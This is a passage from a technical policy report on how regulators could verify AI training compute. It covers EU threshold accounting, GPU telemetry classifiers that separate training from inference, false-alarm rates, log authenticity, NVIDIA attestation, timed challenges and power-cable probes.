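- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behavior) that serve only to diagnose the model
- research that improves the model only through what people learned from it
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers
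- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

These rules depend on what somebody did with the results. In another example, from the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning with 10^24 FLOP would therefore make a company the provider of a model that originally took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but not of one that took 2 × 10^25, even though its GPUs could give the same readings in both cases.

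### Training that looks like inference, and the reverse

The table applies the Commission's cumulative rule to five cases where a verifier and an operator could disagree about what the chips were doing. "Probably" marks cases where the annex has no specific rule.

| Case | What the chips did | Did it change weights? | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Forward passes | Not in this phase | Probably |
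| Generating synthetic training data | Forward passes | No | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Evaluating a model during its training | Forward passes | No | No |
| Training that the developer abandons | Complete training steps | Yes, but nobody uses them | Probably not for the final model |
| Training that discards every update | Forward and backward passes | No | Probably not |

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and the developer trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the developer trains once on every answer, each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to write and 6 to train on, so writing takes a quarter of the total compute. But if the developer writes ten answers for every one it trains on, writing takes 20 of every 26 FLOP.

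Generation takes an even larger share of chip time than of operations, because it uses the chip less efficiently than training does. If the chips generate at 10 percent of their peak rate and train at 40 percent, generation takes 57 percent of the time when the developer trains on every answer and 93 percent when it trains on one in ten. A developer may also generate the answers on separate GPUs, which then never perform a backward pass and look to a verifier like chips serving customers.

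The compute used to generate the answers probably counts toward the European threshold, because the answers contribute to the model's capabilities and the nearest specific rule, on synthetic data, also supports counting it. Whether the compute used for scoring counts is less clear, because the annex lets a provider leave out the compute for training a reward model but doesn't mention the compute for running it.

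Generating synthetic data can take a lot of computation without any training steps. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a 200-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40 percent of the threshold. If the data are not publicly accessible, the provider must count all of this computation, including the samples it later rejects. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100. If the data are publicly accessible, the provider doesn't have to count any of this computation, since the data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Whether a month of inference counts therefore depends on whether the developer posts the dataset, which could happen well after the log ends.

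A failed data-generation experiment doesn't count either, if the developer throws the results away. Treating it differently from the 90 rejected samples makes sense as policy, because those samples were a step in producing the ten good ones, but no reading from the chip could help a verifier tell the two cases apart.

Evaluation during a run pauses training while the GPUs run the model on test questions. This changes no weights, and the annex exempts it as diagnosis, so a verifier who adds up everything the GPUs did between the start and end of the run will get a total that is somewhat too high. The exemption is open to dispute if the developer uses the test results to choose among saved versions of the model, because the evaluation then arguably improves the released model.

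An abandoned run involves real training, but it can be hard to decide which model that training belongs to. Suppose a run reaches 6 × 10^24 FLOP before its developer discovers a fault, goes back to weights saved at 4 × 10^24, and trains for another 5 × 10^24. The chips have executed 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold, but only 9 × 10^24 went into the finished weights. The discarded 2 × 10^24 probably falls under the exemption for compute that contributed to the model only through what people learned from it. A government enforcing a ban on large training runs might want to count it anyway, because somebody may have kept a copy of the abandoned weights.

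Kimpson tested the case of discarded updates by including some fine-tuning runs that threw away every update, so the model never learned anything. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of inference and an idle chip, and it flags any current that looks different from those. It flagged every window of a run with discarded updates, just as it did for real training, so Kimpson says that a flag doesn't show that anyone trained a model.

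An operator could have an innocent reason for such a run, such as testing new servers under a realistic load, but it could also falsely give that reason after a real training run. To tell the two apart, the verifier would have to compare the weights from before and after the run, for example with fingerprints of the kind Shavit proposed, which would match if the weights had not changed.

### The estimate from hardware use

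The Commission's 30 percent margin applies to the figure that the provider reports, which makes it generous near a threshold. A provider who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be within it even if the true total were 1.04 × 10^25. Whatever method it uses, the provider must document its assumptions. For an estimate from GPU usage, the annex gives this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of GPUs, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of each GPU and U the average "GPU utilisation". If the number of GPUs changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the European Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent utilization, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

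The annex doesn't define utilization, so the estimate depends on which measure a provider uses. A provider who used the figure from nvidia-smi, which can be close to 100 percent throughout a run, would get an estimate twice as high for the same model. OFU is better, but it includes recomputation, which the Commission lets providers leave out, so strict MFU fits the rule more closely. But even when a run recomputes the whole forward pass, recomputation makes up only about 25 percent of an OFU-based estimate, which is within the margin.

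The 50 percent utilization in the Commission's example is an assumption. The annex uses the same figure for an image generator trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, which puts its training compute at about 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for general-purpose models. At the 25 percent that NVIDIA's own training jobs averaged, the total would be about half the threshold.

The annex also tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This spares verifiers from deciding how to weight an 8-bit operation, but it also means that uncertainty about the number format carries over in full to the legal total.

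Even perfect readings would supply only part of the formula. A verifier can look up H for each type of chip and check U against telemetry, but N and L cover only the GPUs and hours that went into the model, so the provider has to sort its chips by purpose before it can apply the formula. A company whose 100,000 H100s all run at 40 percent of their peak BF16 rate for thirty days would report about 10^25 FLOP if it had used 10,000 of them for training and half as much if it had used 5,000, even though the utilization log could be the same in both cases.

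## Recognizing training from patterns over time

Two chips can draw the same average power for an hour even if one ran steadily and the other switched between high and low power every few seconds. Training tends to cause such switching because it repeats the same step thousands of times, whereas the activity of a chip serving users depends mostly on what they send. A verifier with one reading per chip per second can look for these patterns, which monthly totals hide. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to do this, and it was about 98 percent accurate in their tests. If a regulator applied it to a very large fleet, most of its alarms could still be false.

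### What repeats during training

In a large training run, each chip processes its share of the batch and then exchanges gradients with the other chips before the next step begins. Power is high during the forward and backward passes and falls during the exchange. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, estimate that the computing phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. Estimates of how far power falls vary widely. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that the power draw of large clusters can fall by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulate a drop of about 30 percent. The size of the drop presumably depends on how much of the exchange the software can overlap with computation.

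Power also dips during the optimizer update, which involves little arithmetic. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that this update was the clearest sign of training in an H200's supply current, recorded with an external probe.

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a rough length for each step, not counting the exchange:

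step time = (6 × parameters × tokens per batch) ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on batches of 4 million tokens, and each H100 executes 400 trillion FLOP per second. A step takes about 4.2 seconds on 1,000 chips and 0.42 seconds on 10,000. The rhythm of a training job therefore depends on how many chips share the work.

Patterns also occur within a step and over many steps. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 fine-tuning runs. The forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass as a longer and more variable one. One step can contain several such pairs, because developers often sum the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. At intervals, the program also saves a checkpoint, a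 copy of the weights from which training can resume. Computation largely stops during the save, and power falls close to the level of a GPU that is ready but idle.

During training, memory use usually rises at the start, as the program loads the weights and makes room for gradients, optimizer data and intermediate results, and then stays flat because each step needs the same space. This pattern is weak evidence of training by itself, because software for serving language models also often reserves most of a GPU's memory at startup and keeps it.

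### Rhythms in serving

The power draw of a chip that serves customers is less regular because it follows the number of active requests, as *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows. In the 405 serving runs that Wang and colleagues recorded, the timing of incoming requests affected the shape of the power trace more than any other factor. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the chip sometimes ran out of them and went idle.

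Serving can also produce a regular power pattern if the load is constant. Wang and colleagues also kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished. The requests started together and finished at about the same time, so the next group started together too, and the power pattern repeated in about the time it took to answer one request. If each token takes 25 milliseconds, a 512-token answer takes about 13 seconds, and a log with one reading per second would show that cycle clearly.

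Kimpson and colleagues expect similar regularity from servers that only process prompts under a steady load, and from bulk jobs such as running a model on a large set of test questions. The chip's power management can also produce a cycle. On an A100, they measured one lasting roughly two to three seconds whenever the load varied. A verifier therefore can't treat a regular rhythm as proof of training. Checkpoints may be more distinctive, since Wang and colleagues found no comparable large, periodic drops during continuous serving.

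### What one reading per second can capture

A log with one reading per second can only track cycles that last at least two seconds. Shorter cycles appear in the log as longer ones. For example, if a training step takes 1.1 seconds, each reading falls 0.1 seconds earlier in the cycle than the one before, so the log shows a pattern that repeats every 11 seconds. The default power reading on an H100 is also an average over the past second, which flattens much of the variation within such a short cycle.

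Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power readings for a whole data center to test how sampling rate and averaging affect the detection of training. Their detector searched five-minute stretches of data for a cycle repeating about once per second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It found nearly all of the training when the meter took at least two readings per second, but only 33 percent at one reading per second. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection by nearly the same amount, even at 20 readings per second.

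A real training run's rhythm also drifts, because each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, and heat or network congestion can slow a chip for hours. In the same simulation, a method that assumed a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs, but 59 percent when the frequency, about one cycle per second, typically drifted by a tenth of a cycle per second. The paper's own detector, which tracked the changing frequency, detected at least 96 percent even with much larger drift.

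A single GPU's power draw may vary too little within each training step to help identify training. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 training at full load, with no other chips to wait for, and its power draw of roughly 370 watts varied by only a few watts over each step. Power readings taken once a second are therefore better suited to detecting checkpoints and steps that take several seconds than to detecting shorter steps.

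### Nine readings from 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari recorded their nine NVML readings once a second during 1,404 runs, which averaged a little under three minutes. They used nine GPU models: two versions of the A100, two of the H100, the H200, the B200 and three consumer chips.

| Work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image recognition, GPT-2, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters split across GPUs |
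| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to resemble other work |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, with some image and speech models |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle GPUs |

They divided each run into 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds, and summarized each window in 166 numbers, called features:

- 117 features describe the readings one at a time, with 13 statistics for each, such as the average, the maximum and the spread.
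- 15 features are autocorrelations, which measure how closely utilization, power or memory use follows its own values from 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. If power has a ten-second cycle, its autocorrelation is high at 10 and 20 seconds.
- The other 34 features include the ratio of power to utilization, the trend in memory use, the time memory takes to level off and the strength of any regular cycle in power.

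The classifier is a random forest, in this case 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The two-stage version meant for actual use has one forest to separate AI from other work and another to separate training from inference.

The researchers split the runs into five groups and classified each group with a forest trained on the other four. Accuracy was 98.2 percent. The classifier flagged 98.9 percent of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures come from the two-stage version or from a single forest. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8 percent, so how the features combine seems to matter as well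 as their individual values.

The classifier probably gets much of its information from the levels of the readings, their short-term variation and memory use. The results don't show that it relies mainly on the repeated steps. Its accuracy was 98.15 percent with five-second windows, almost the same as with 30-second ones, although the five readings in a five-second window can't show a ten-second cycle and can barely show a four-second one.

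An earlier experiment also suggests that the order of readings may matter less than one would expect. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published a dataset of 3,430 labeled jobs from an MIT computing cluster. The task was to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was running. Each sample covered about a minute, with 540 readings from each of seven GPU sensors. The most accurate method reduced a sample to 28 numbers measuring how much each sensor varied and how closely each pair of sensors moved together. Shuffling the 540 moments would not change these numbers. A random forest using them was 93.0 percent accurate on samples from the middle of jobs, while neural networks that processed the readings in order reached at most 92.1 percent.

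The labeled jobs in the MIT challenge were all AI training, so its results are about telling one network from another, not training from inference. They also suggest that a job's first minute is the hardest to classify, perhaps because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network. The best accuracy for that minute was 83 percent. Startup is a large part of a three-minute run but almost none of a month-long one. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier might therefore do better on most of a long run than on their short ones, though their runs were too short to show how it handles the checkpoints and interruptions of a month of training.

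### New workloads and new chips

Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from one run in the same group, so the classifier never trained and tested on parts of the same run. But they ran many workloads several times, and runs of the same workload could fall in different groups. The 98.2 percent therefore partly measures how well the classifier recognizes programs it has already seen. In a stricter test on ordinary work, they left one workload at a time out of training, and an early version of the classifier averaged 97.6 percent on the workloads it had not seen. This is good evidence that it does more than memorize programs, although an average can hide a few workloads that it nearly always gets wrong.

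The classifier also seems to transfer well to new hardware if its training data include enough kinds of chips. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was 100 percent for every held-out model except the B200, where it was 99.8 percent (the paper's text gives 99.4 percent). Training on only one GPU model gave worse results. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when a classifier trained on one data-center model was tested on another, but often fell below 50 percent when a classifier trained on a consumer chip was tested on data-center chips.

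Accuracy was oddly higher on unfamiliar chips than in the main test, which included data from every chip. The researchers also report 100 percent accuracy on new, undisguised runs, but the 3.06 percent of false alarms came from inference and other work that was also undisguised. The perfect scores may cover only some of the runs, or be based on whole runs instead of windows. The left-out chips had also run many of the same programs as the other eight, so the test shows that the classifier can handle a new chip, but not whether it can handle a new chip running unfamiliar work.

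Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs. They attribute this partly to the classifier learning to recognize NVLink traffic. None of their nine readings measures that traffic, so they can't test this explanation with their data. The GPUs' waits for one another might have shown up in power or utilization instead. They also mention sustained tensor-core use as a sign of AI work, but the readings don't measure that either. DCGM reports both NVLink traffic and tensor activity, so a future experiment could add them and measure the difference.

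The experiments used at most eight GPUs, always within one machine, and the disguised training relied on PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. A frontier run uses thousands of GPUs in many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because the chips communicate so much, which is plausible but untested. Their data also include no multi-user serving. This is the most serious gap for an operator that claims to be serving customers, because the classifier would have to recognize that work as inference. The classifier could produce more false alarms than in the experiments if the load is steady and the chips are busy, or fewer if irregular requests make the activity less regular.

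Detection of disguised training also fell as low as 43 percent when the classifier had not seen the type of disguise before.

### How many alarms are right

In the main test, 97.4 percent of the windows that the classifier flagged really were training (its precision). A regulator shouldn't expect the same, because precision depends on how common training is. The reported rates imply that about 54 percent of the test windows were training. If p is the share of windows that are training, then

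share of alarms that are right = 0.989p ÷ (0.989p + 0.0306 × (1 − p))

Suppose 5 percent of windows come from training. In 10,000 windows, the classifier flags about 495 of the 500 training windows and about 291 of the other 9,500, so about 63 percent of its 786 alarms are correct. If only 1 percent of windows come from training, it flags 99 of the 100 training windows and 303 others, so only about 25 percent of its alarms are correct.

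| Share of windows that are training | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 54% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

False alarms matter most for the largest fleets. To reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within thirty days, the operator with 10,000 H100s would have to use nearly all of them for training at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit rate. Almost every window would then be training, so false alarms would hardly matter. An operator with 100,000 H100s could reach the threshold in about two months using 5 percent of its chips, or in about ten months using 1 percent, and most of its windows could come from other work. The largest operators also can't clear themselves by showing that their total computation was low.

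If the operator with 10,000 H100s did no training, every alarm would be false. Over thirty days, each chip would produce 86,400 windows of 30 seconds, or 864 million across the fleet. At the tested false-alarm rate, about 26 million of those windows would trigger an alarm, too many for the regulator to investigate individually.

A regulator could estimate the amount of training from the share of windows flagged across the whole fleet, but only by assuming that the classifier's false-positive rate is the same for this operator's customers as it was in the experiments. If the classifier flagged 8 percent of windows, rather than the 3.06 percent expected without any training, the test rates would imply that about 5 percent of windows were training. But if the operator's particular service triggers false alarms 8 percent of the time, there may have been no training at all. The regulator would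 need readings from known examples of that service to tell the difference.

The regulator could also set a stricter threshold. The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, and Rahman and Tajdari note that users can choose how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. If 1 percent of windows are training and recall stays the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11 percent for 90 percent of alarms to be right. That is 28 times lower than in the main test. A stricter threshold would normally also miss more training.

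A window that the classifier doesn't flag is more informative than one it flags. If 5 percent of all windows contain training, only about 0.06 percent of unflagged windows do, provided that the classifier's error rates are the same as in the test and nobody is disguising the work.

### Errors that last for hours

Training runs last much longer than 30 seconds, so a verifier could wait for several alarms in a row. But errors in successive windows aren't independent. In the experiments, each window shared half of its readings with the next. Even without that overlap, a chip often does the same work for hours, and whatever caused one error is likely to cause another. Ten false alarms in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if errors were independent, in which case the chance would be 0.0306 to the tenth power, or less than one in a quadrillion.

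Suppose 10,000 chips are all serving customers and the classifier wrongly flags 3.06 percent of their windows as training. If the errors are spread evenly, each chip triggers about 88 brief false alarms a day, and requiring ten in a row would remove nearly all of them. But the overall false-positive rate would be the same if 306 chips were running a service that the classifier always mistakes for training and the others triggered no alarms. Those 306 chips would pass any test of persistence and would look just like a group of chips on a long training job.

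Missed training can also be persistent. A 1.1 percent miss rate could mean that the classifier misses 1.1 percent of the windows in every training run, which would hardly matter, or that it misses every window in about one run in ninety. Monitoring more chips doesn't necessarily help, because chips working on the same job produce similar readings and may all be misclassified in the same way.

A verifier should therefore measure how often a detector raises false alarms over long, continuous recordings of realistic work. Kimpson did this with an external probe, raising an alarm only when the detector flagged three of five successive windows and counting the false alarms per hour. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms could be more strongly correlated at a real site than in their simulated data center, because the same background jobs may run for weeks. They recommend setting the detector's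 threshold with recordings from that site.

### What an alarm leaves open

A correct alarm from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier means that a chip was training during a particular half minute, but it doesn't identify the model. The MIT challenge shows that GPU readings can distinguish among networks on a known list, but a developer's new model would not be on that list. Even knowing the architecture wouldn't reveal who was training it or on what data.

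More detailed counters can reveal something about a model's size. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute to read counters for individual kernels and checks them against a claimed model size. This works because the amount of arithmetic in the matrix multiplications depends on the model's dimensions. The method is not designed to detect training. According to the project's code page (sept-usc, *Wave*), the tests cover inference and use claimed limits 25 percent below and above the true size. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. That might be acceptable for a brief inspection, but not for monitoring chips all month.

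An alarm also doesn't show how large the training run is. A verifier could estimate how much training the fleet did by adding up the operations in all flagged windows, but a total of 10^25 FLOP could come from one model at the European threshold or ten models each at a tenth of it.

The timing of pauses might help a verifier group chips by job, since chips on the same job stop and start together. But according to Wang and colleagues, the power draw of chips that serve a model together also changes together. Readings taken once a second would also blur the timing of short steps. Even a correct grouping would cover only the period in the log. A developer could train for a month, stop, and continue from the same weights a few weeks later on different chips. To add the two periods together, the verifier would need to know that both trained the same model.

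## Whether the readings are authentic and complete

A classifier or an operation count is only as good as the rows that go into it. A regulator who receives a month of telemetry from an operator needs to check three properties:

- A row is authentic if the chip it names produced it and nobody has changed it since.
- A row is fresh if the chip produced it at the time stated.
- A record is complete if it leaves out no chip and no hour.

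Authenticity, freshness and completeness can each fail separately, and for innocent reasons. A server whose clock is a day slow produces authentic rows with the wrong timestamps. A month of authentic, fresh rows is incomplete if it covers only 9,000 of an operator's 10,000 chips.

### What an ordinary log guarantees

If the operator controls the machine, an ordinary log guarantees none of the three. The chip's counters may be accurate, but the operator administers all the software between them and the log file. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log, which would reveal any later change to the record. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that telemetry can't be trusted on its own against an operator who controls both the hardware and the software. A better classifier doesn't help, because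 it would still be analyzing whatever the operator supplied.

A cloud provider that monitors a tenant can trust its own log, but a regulator who relies on that log has to trust the provider instead of the tenant. The log also covers only the provider's chips, and the tenant may be renting others elsewhere.

Gaps can appear even when nobody is hiding anything, because engineers have to pause DCGM's profiling readings to use a developer profiler. According to NVIDIA, the readings stay blank until somebody resumes collection, and the pause applies to every GPU that the same copy of DCGM monitors. An engineer who spends an hour profiling one GPU in an eight-GPU server may therefore leave an hour's gap in the readings for all eight.

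A blank is not evidence of either concealment or an idle chip. The verifier should ask who paused collection, on which server and why, and then check the answer against other readings. Readings of power draw, memory in use and cumulative energy should continue through the pause because they don't come from the profiling counters. If the energy counters of the other seven chips rose only at their idle rate during that hour, those chips did very little.

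The verifier can also assume the worst about unexplained gaps and check whether the conclusion still holds. For 10,000 H100s averaging 5 percent OFU, the cautious ceiling for a month was about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 4 × 10^24 below the European threshold. If every chip ran at full FP8 speed whenever its readings were blank, using up that margin would take about 55 blank hours per chip. A few hours of gaps therefore wouldn't change the conclusion, but an operator closer to the threshold would have to explain nearly all of its gaps.

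This method works only for chips on the operator's list. A chip left off the list leaves no gap in the log, and the other chips' readings can look normal. To find an unlisted chip, the verifier needs a source outside the log, such as sales records or a physical inspection.

### What a GPU signs about itself

Recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs can produce signed statements about themselves, a process called attestation. NVIDIA describes its purpose as proving that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. On an H100 it works roughly as follows:

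1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip's fuses. Every chip has a different key, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The party doing the checking sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
3. The chip returns a signed report containing the nonce and measurements of its firmware and settings. A measurement here is a cryptographic fingerprint and has nothing to do with power or activity.
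4. The checking party verifies the signature and the certificate, makes sure that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

The signature ties the attestation report to a particular chip, and the nonce shows that the chip produced it after the request. An ordinary log lacks both guarantees, and attestation provides them only for the contents of the report.

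NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that a check can establish, including the status of the certificates, the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements and the nonce match, the hardware model, a device identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. An optional entry identifies the GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs. The list has no entry for utilization, power, clock speed or number of operations, so a chip that trained a model all month could return the same report as one that stood idle.

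The GPU's signature also does not cover all of the software that handles the readings. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the GPU signs measurements of its built-in firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the host computer's driver, which the readings pass through before they are logged. Confirming that the driver is genuine would take a separate check of the host.

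Attestation is still useful for checking the operator's list of chips. If a regulator sends a different nonce to each of 10,000 listed GPUs and receives 10,000 valid reports with different device identifiers, the operator has access to at least that many genuine GPUs. The regulator can't tell from the reports whether the operator has more.

A verifier cannot use full confidential computing to make an H100's performance counters more trustworthy, because NVIDIA disables all of them in that mode. Confidential computing protects a customer's data and programs from whoever administers the machine, and patterns of activity could leak information about the protected work. Power readings may remain available because they come from a sensor, not a performance counter. A developer version of the mode turns the counters back on but switches off security protections, and NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release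 notes that attestation will fail for a GPU in that version.

According to the same release notes, each confidential virtual machine can use only one GPU on both Hopper and Blackwell, a restriction that NVIDIA calls temporary. A separate mode lets eight Hopper GPUs work together, but it leaves the traffic between them unencrypted and doesn't support profilers such as Nsight. NVIDIA designed these modes to keep customers' work private, so they fit a regulator's needs badly.

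### Telemetry that leaves the building

NVIDIA already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects telemetry and attestation together. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves. It is now generally available and free to owners and operators of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs and to cloud tenants. A small program on each server, called an agent, streams readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where customers can look for faults, overheating and idle chips.

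The agent gathers most of the readings that a verifier would ask for. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists, among other things:

- the serial number of each GPU and the time when its server last booted
- GPU utilization, SM activity, SM occupancy and tensor activity, including separate figures for three families of tensor instruction
- clock speeds, power draw and the energy used since the driver was last reloaded
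- bytes sent and received over NVLink and PCIe

These include both of the readings that OFU requires, and the boot times would show when running totals might have gone back to zero.

The service treats its two kinds of data very differently:

| | Configuration evidence | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Identity, firmware and settings | Activity, clocks, power, energy and traffic |
| Signed on the GPU | Yes | NVIDIA describes no signature |
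| How often | Daily or on demand | Continuously |
| Supported chips | Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin |

Because H100s are Hopper chips, the operator with 10,000 of them could stream telemetry but couldn't use the service's attestation. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* adds that the service's attestation applies only to machines not in confidential-computing mode. An H100 can attest itself within confidential computing, but its performance counters are disabled in that mode.

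Fleet Intelligence could still improve on a file that the operator keeps. Once a row reaches NVIDIA, the operator can't revise it when a regulator later asks for it, provided that NVIDIA preserves what it received. The time of arrival also shows that the row existed by then, but not that it was right when it left the server. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but the agent still runs on a machine that the operator controls.

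The service also can't show that the readings are complete, because the operator chooses which servers to enroll. NVIDIA built it to help companies monitor their own machines, and they have little reason to falsify or omit their own data. To use the data, a regulator would need access to it, a rule requiring enrollment, and an independent list of chips to compare with those enrolled.

### Three guarantees the hardware would have to give

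Against an operator who owns the hardware, the telemetry classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built depends on three guarantees:

| Guarantee | What it protects | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reading | The values on their way from the counters to the monitoring program | GPUs with signed firmware, but no protected route for the readings |
| Signed channel | The values on their way to the verifier, including when the chip produced them | Chip keys and nonces, used for configuration reports |
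| Verified monitoring software | The monitoring program, its method of summarizing the readings and its classifier | Secure boot and protected areas in processors, not yet combined into such a monitor |

All three are necessary. A signature added after the values have left the protected route shows only that the values haven't changed since they were signed. Genuine, signed readings are also of little use if somebody has replaced the program that interprets them.

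The signed channel looks closest to existing technology, since the GPU already has a key and answers fresh challenges. NVIDIA might be able to add a few running totals to the report the chip signs. That would be a new feature, and NVIDIA would have to prevent the operator from altering the totals. Current chips don't protect their counters this way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user can directly control and reset performance counters.

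O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, say a replacement would need secure meters that the user couldn't reset. The meters would count arithmetic operations, tensor-core use and data traffic, and store the totals in counters that can only increase and that keep their values when the power is off. A secure clock would keep real time instead of counting from the last boot. A verifier could then read the counters in January and again in June and trust the difference, even if nobody had kept a log in between.

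Such a counter is hard to build because a busy H100 executes close to 10^15 operations a second, while flash memory, which keeps its data without power, is slow to write and wears out. The researchers suggest keeping the current total in fast memory and copying it to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails.

The chip would also have to withstand physical tampering by its owner. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the protected areas in today's processors were not built for that. Monfared and colleagues are more pessimistic, listing published attacks on the protected areas in Intel and AMD processors and noting that NVIDIA treats advanced physical attacks on its confidential computing as out of scope. A bank that rents GPUs can reasonably accept this risk, since a cloud provider would lose business if customers caught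 it attacking its own machines. A government trying to hide a training run would have more to gain from an attack and could spend months on it.

These features are mostly for future chips, and millions of existing chips will remain in use without them. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that don't depend on the operator's readings.

### Timed challenges

Monfared and colleagues assume that the verifier can trust neither the server nor the GPU. Their verifier sends the GPU a task with random inputs, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. They built four kinds of task:

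| Task | What delays the answer |
|---|---|
| Puzzles that the GPU solves by trial and error | Other work that uses the processors or memory |
| Long chains of calculations, each of which needs the previous result | Other work on the ordinary arithmetic units |
| Large matrix multiplications | Other work on the tensor cores |
| A calculation on random data stored in the GPU's memory | Keeping the data somewhere slower |

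They tested the trial-and-error puzzles on a T4, a small data-center GPU. Answers took longer when a 1.1-billion-parameter language model was running on the same chip, and longer still with a 7-billion-parameter model. But a single late answer is weak evidence that the chip is doing other work, because solving by trial and error depends partly on luck. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the average. A verifier would need about 100 answers to distinguish a 20 percent slowdown clearly from chance. Solving times for the chains of calculations are much more predictable.

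The memory test depends on a GPU reading its own memory much faster than data stored elsewhere. An H100 can read 40 gigabytes from its device memory in about 12 milliseconds, but fetching the same data over PCIe takes at least 600 milliseconds. Because the data are random, the operator can't compress them. The verifier sends its challenges at random times, with up to two minutes between them in the experiments, so the data have to stay in device memory.

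This test could support an operator's claim that its chips were idle. If the random data filled 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, a training program would have only 10 gigabytes left. The test would be far less useful on a chip that serves customers, because that chip needs its memory for the model.

None of the four tasks shows what the competing work was. A slow answer means something else was using the chip, but serving a model would delay the answer just as training would. The tasks also use power and processor time that the operator could otherwise sell, especially if they run continuously.

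Another problem is that the researchers' fingerprint, which is based on tiny rounding differences between types of GPU, identifies the model of a GPU but not the individual chip. An operator could therefore use one H100 to answer a challenge meant for another. The researchers accept this because they aim to stop the operator from passing the task to a different type of hardware. A verifier who had to account for 10,000 particular chips could reduce the problem by challenging all of them at once, since answering on time would then take about 10,000 GPUs. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as heuristic indicators of use rather than proofs.

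### A probe on the power cable

A verifier with access to the building can measure the chip's electricity supply directly. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the wires that power an H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. The probe belongs to the verifier, so the operator's software does not produce or relay the reading.

The researchers made 930 recordings of five seconds each. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, recorded during inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 activities unrelated to AI, including idling. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data. They also recorded disguised training. A classifier trained on other disguises still detected nearly all of it in three out of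 four cases, but did markedly worse in the fourth until the researchers added a rule for detecting the optimizer update.

The researchers did not need such a high sampling rate. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, because most of the useful variation lies below 20,000 cycles per second. The reduced rate, about 39,000 readings a second, is still far faster than telemetry.

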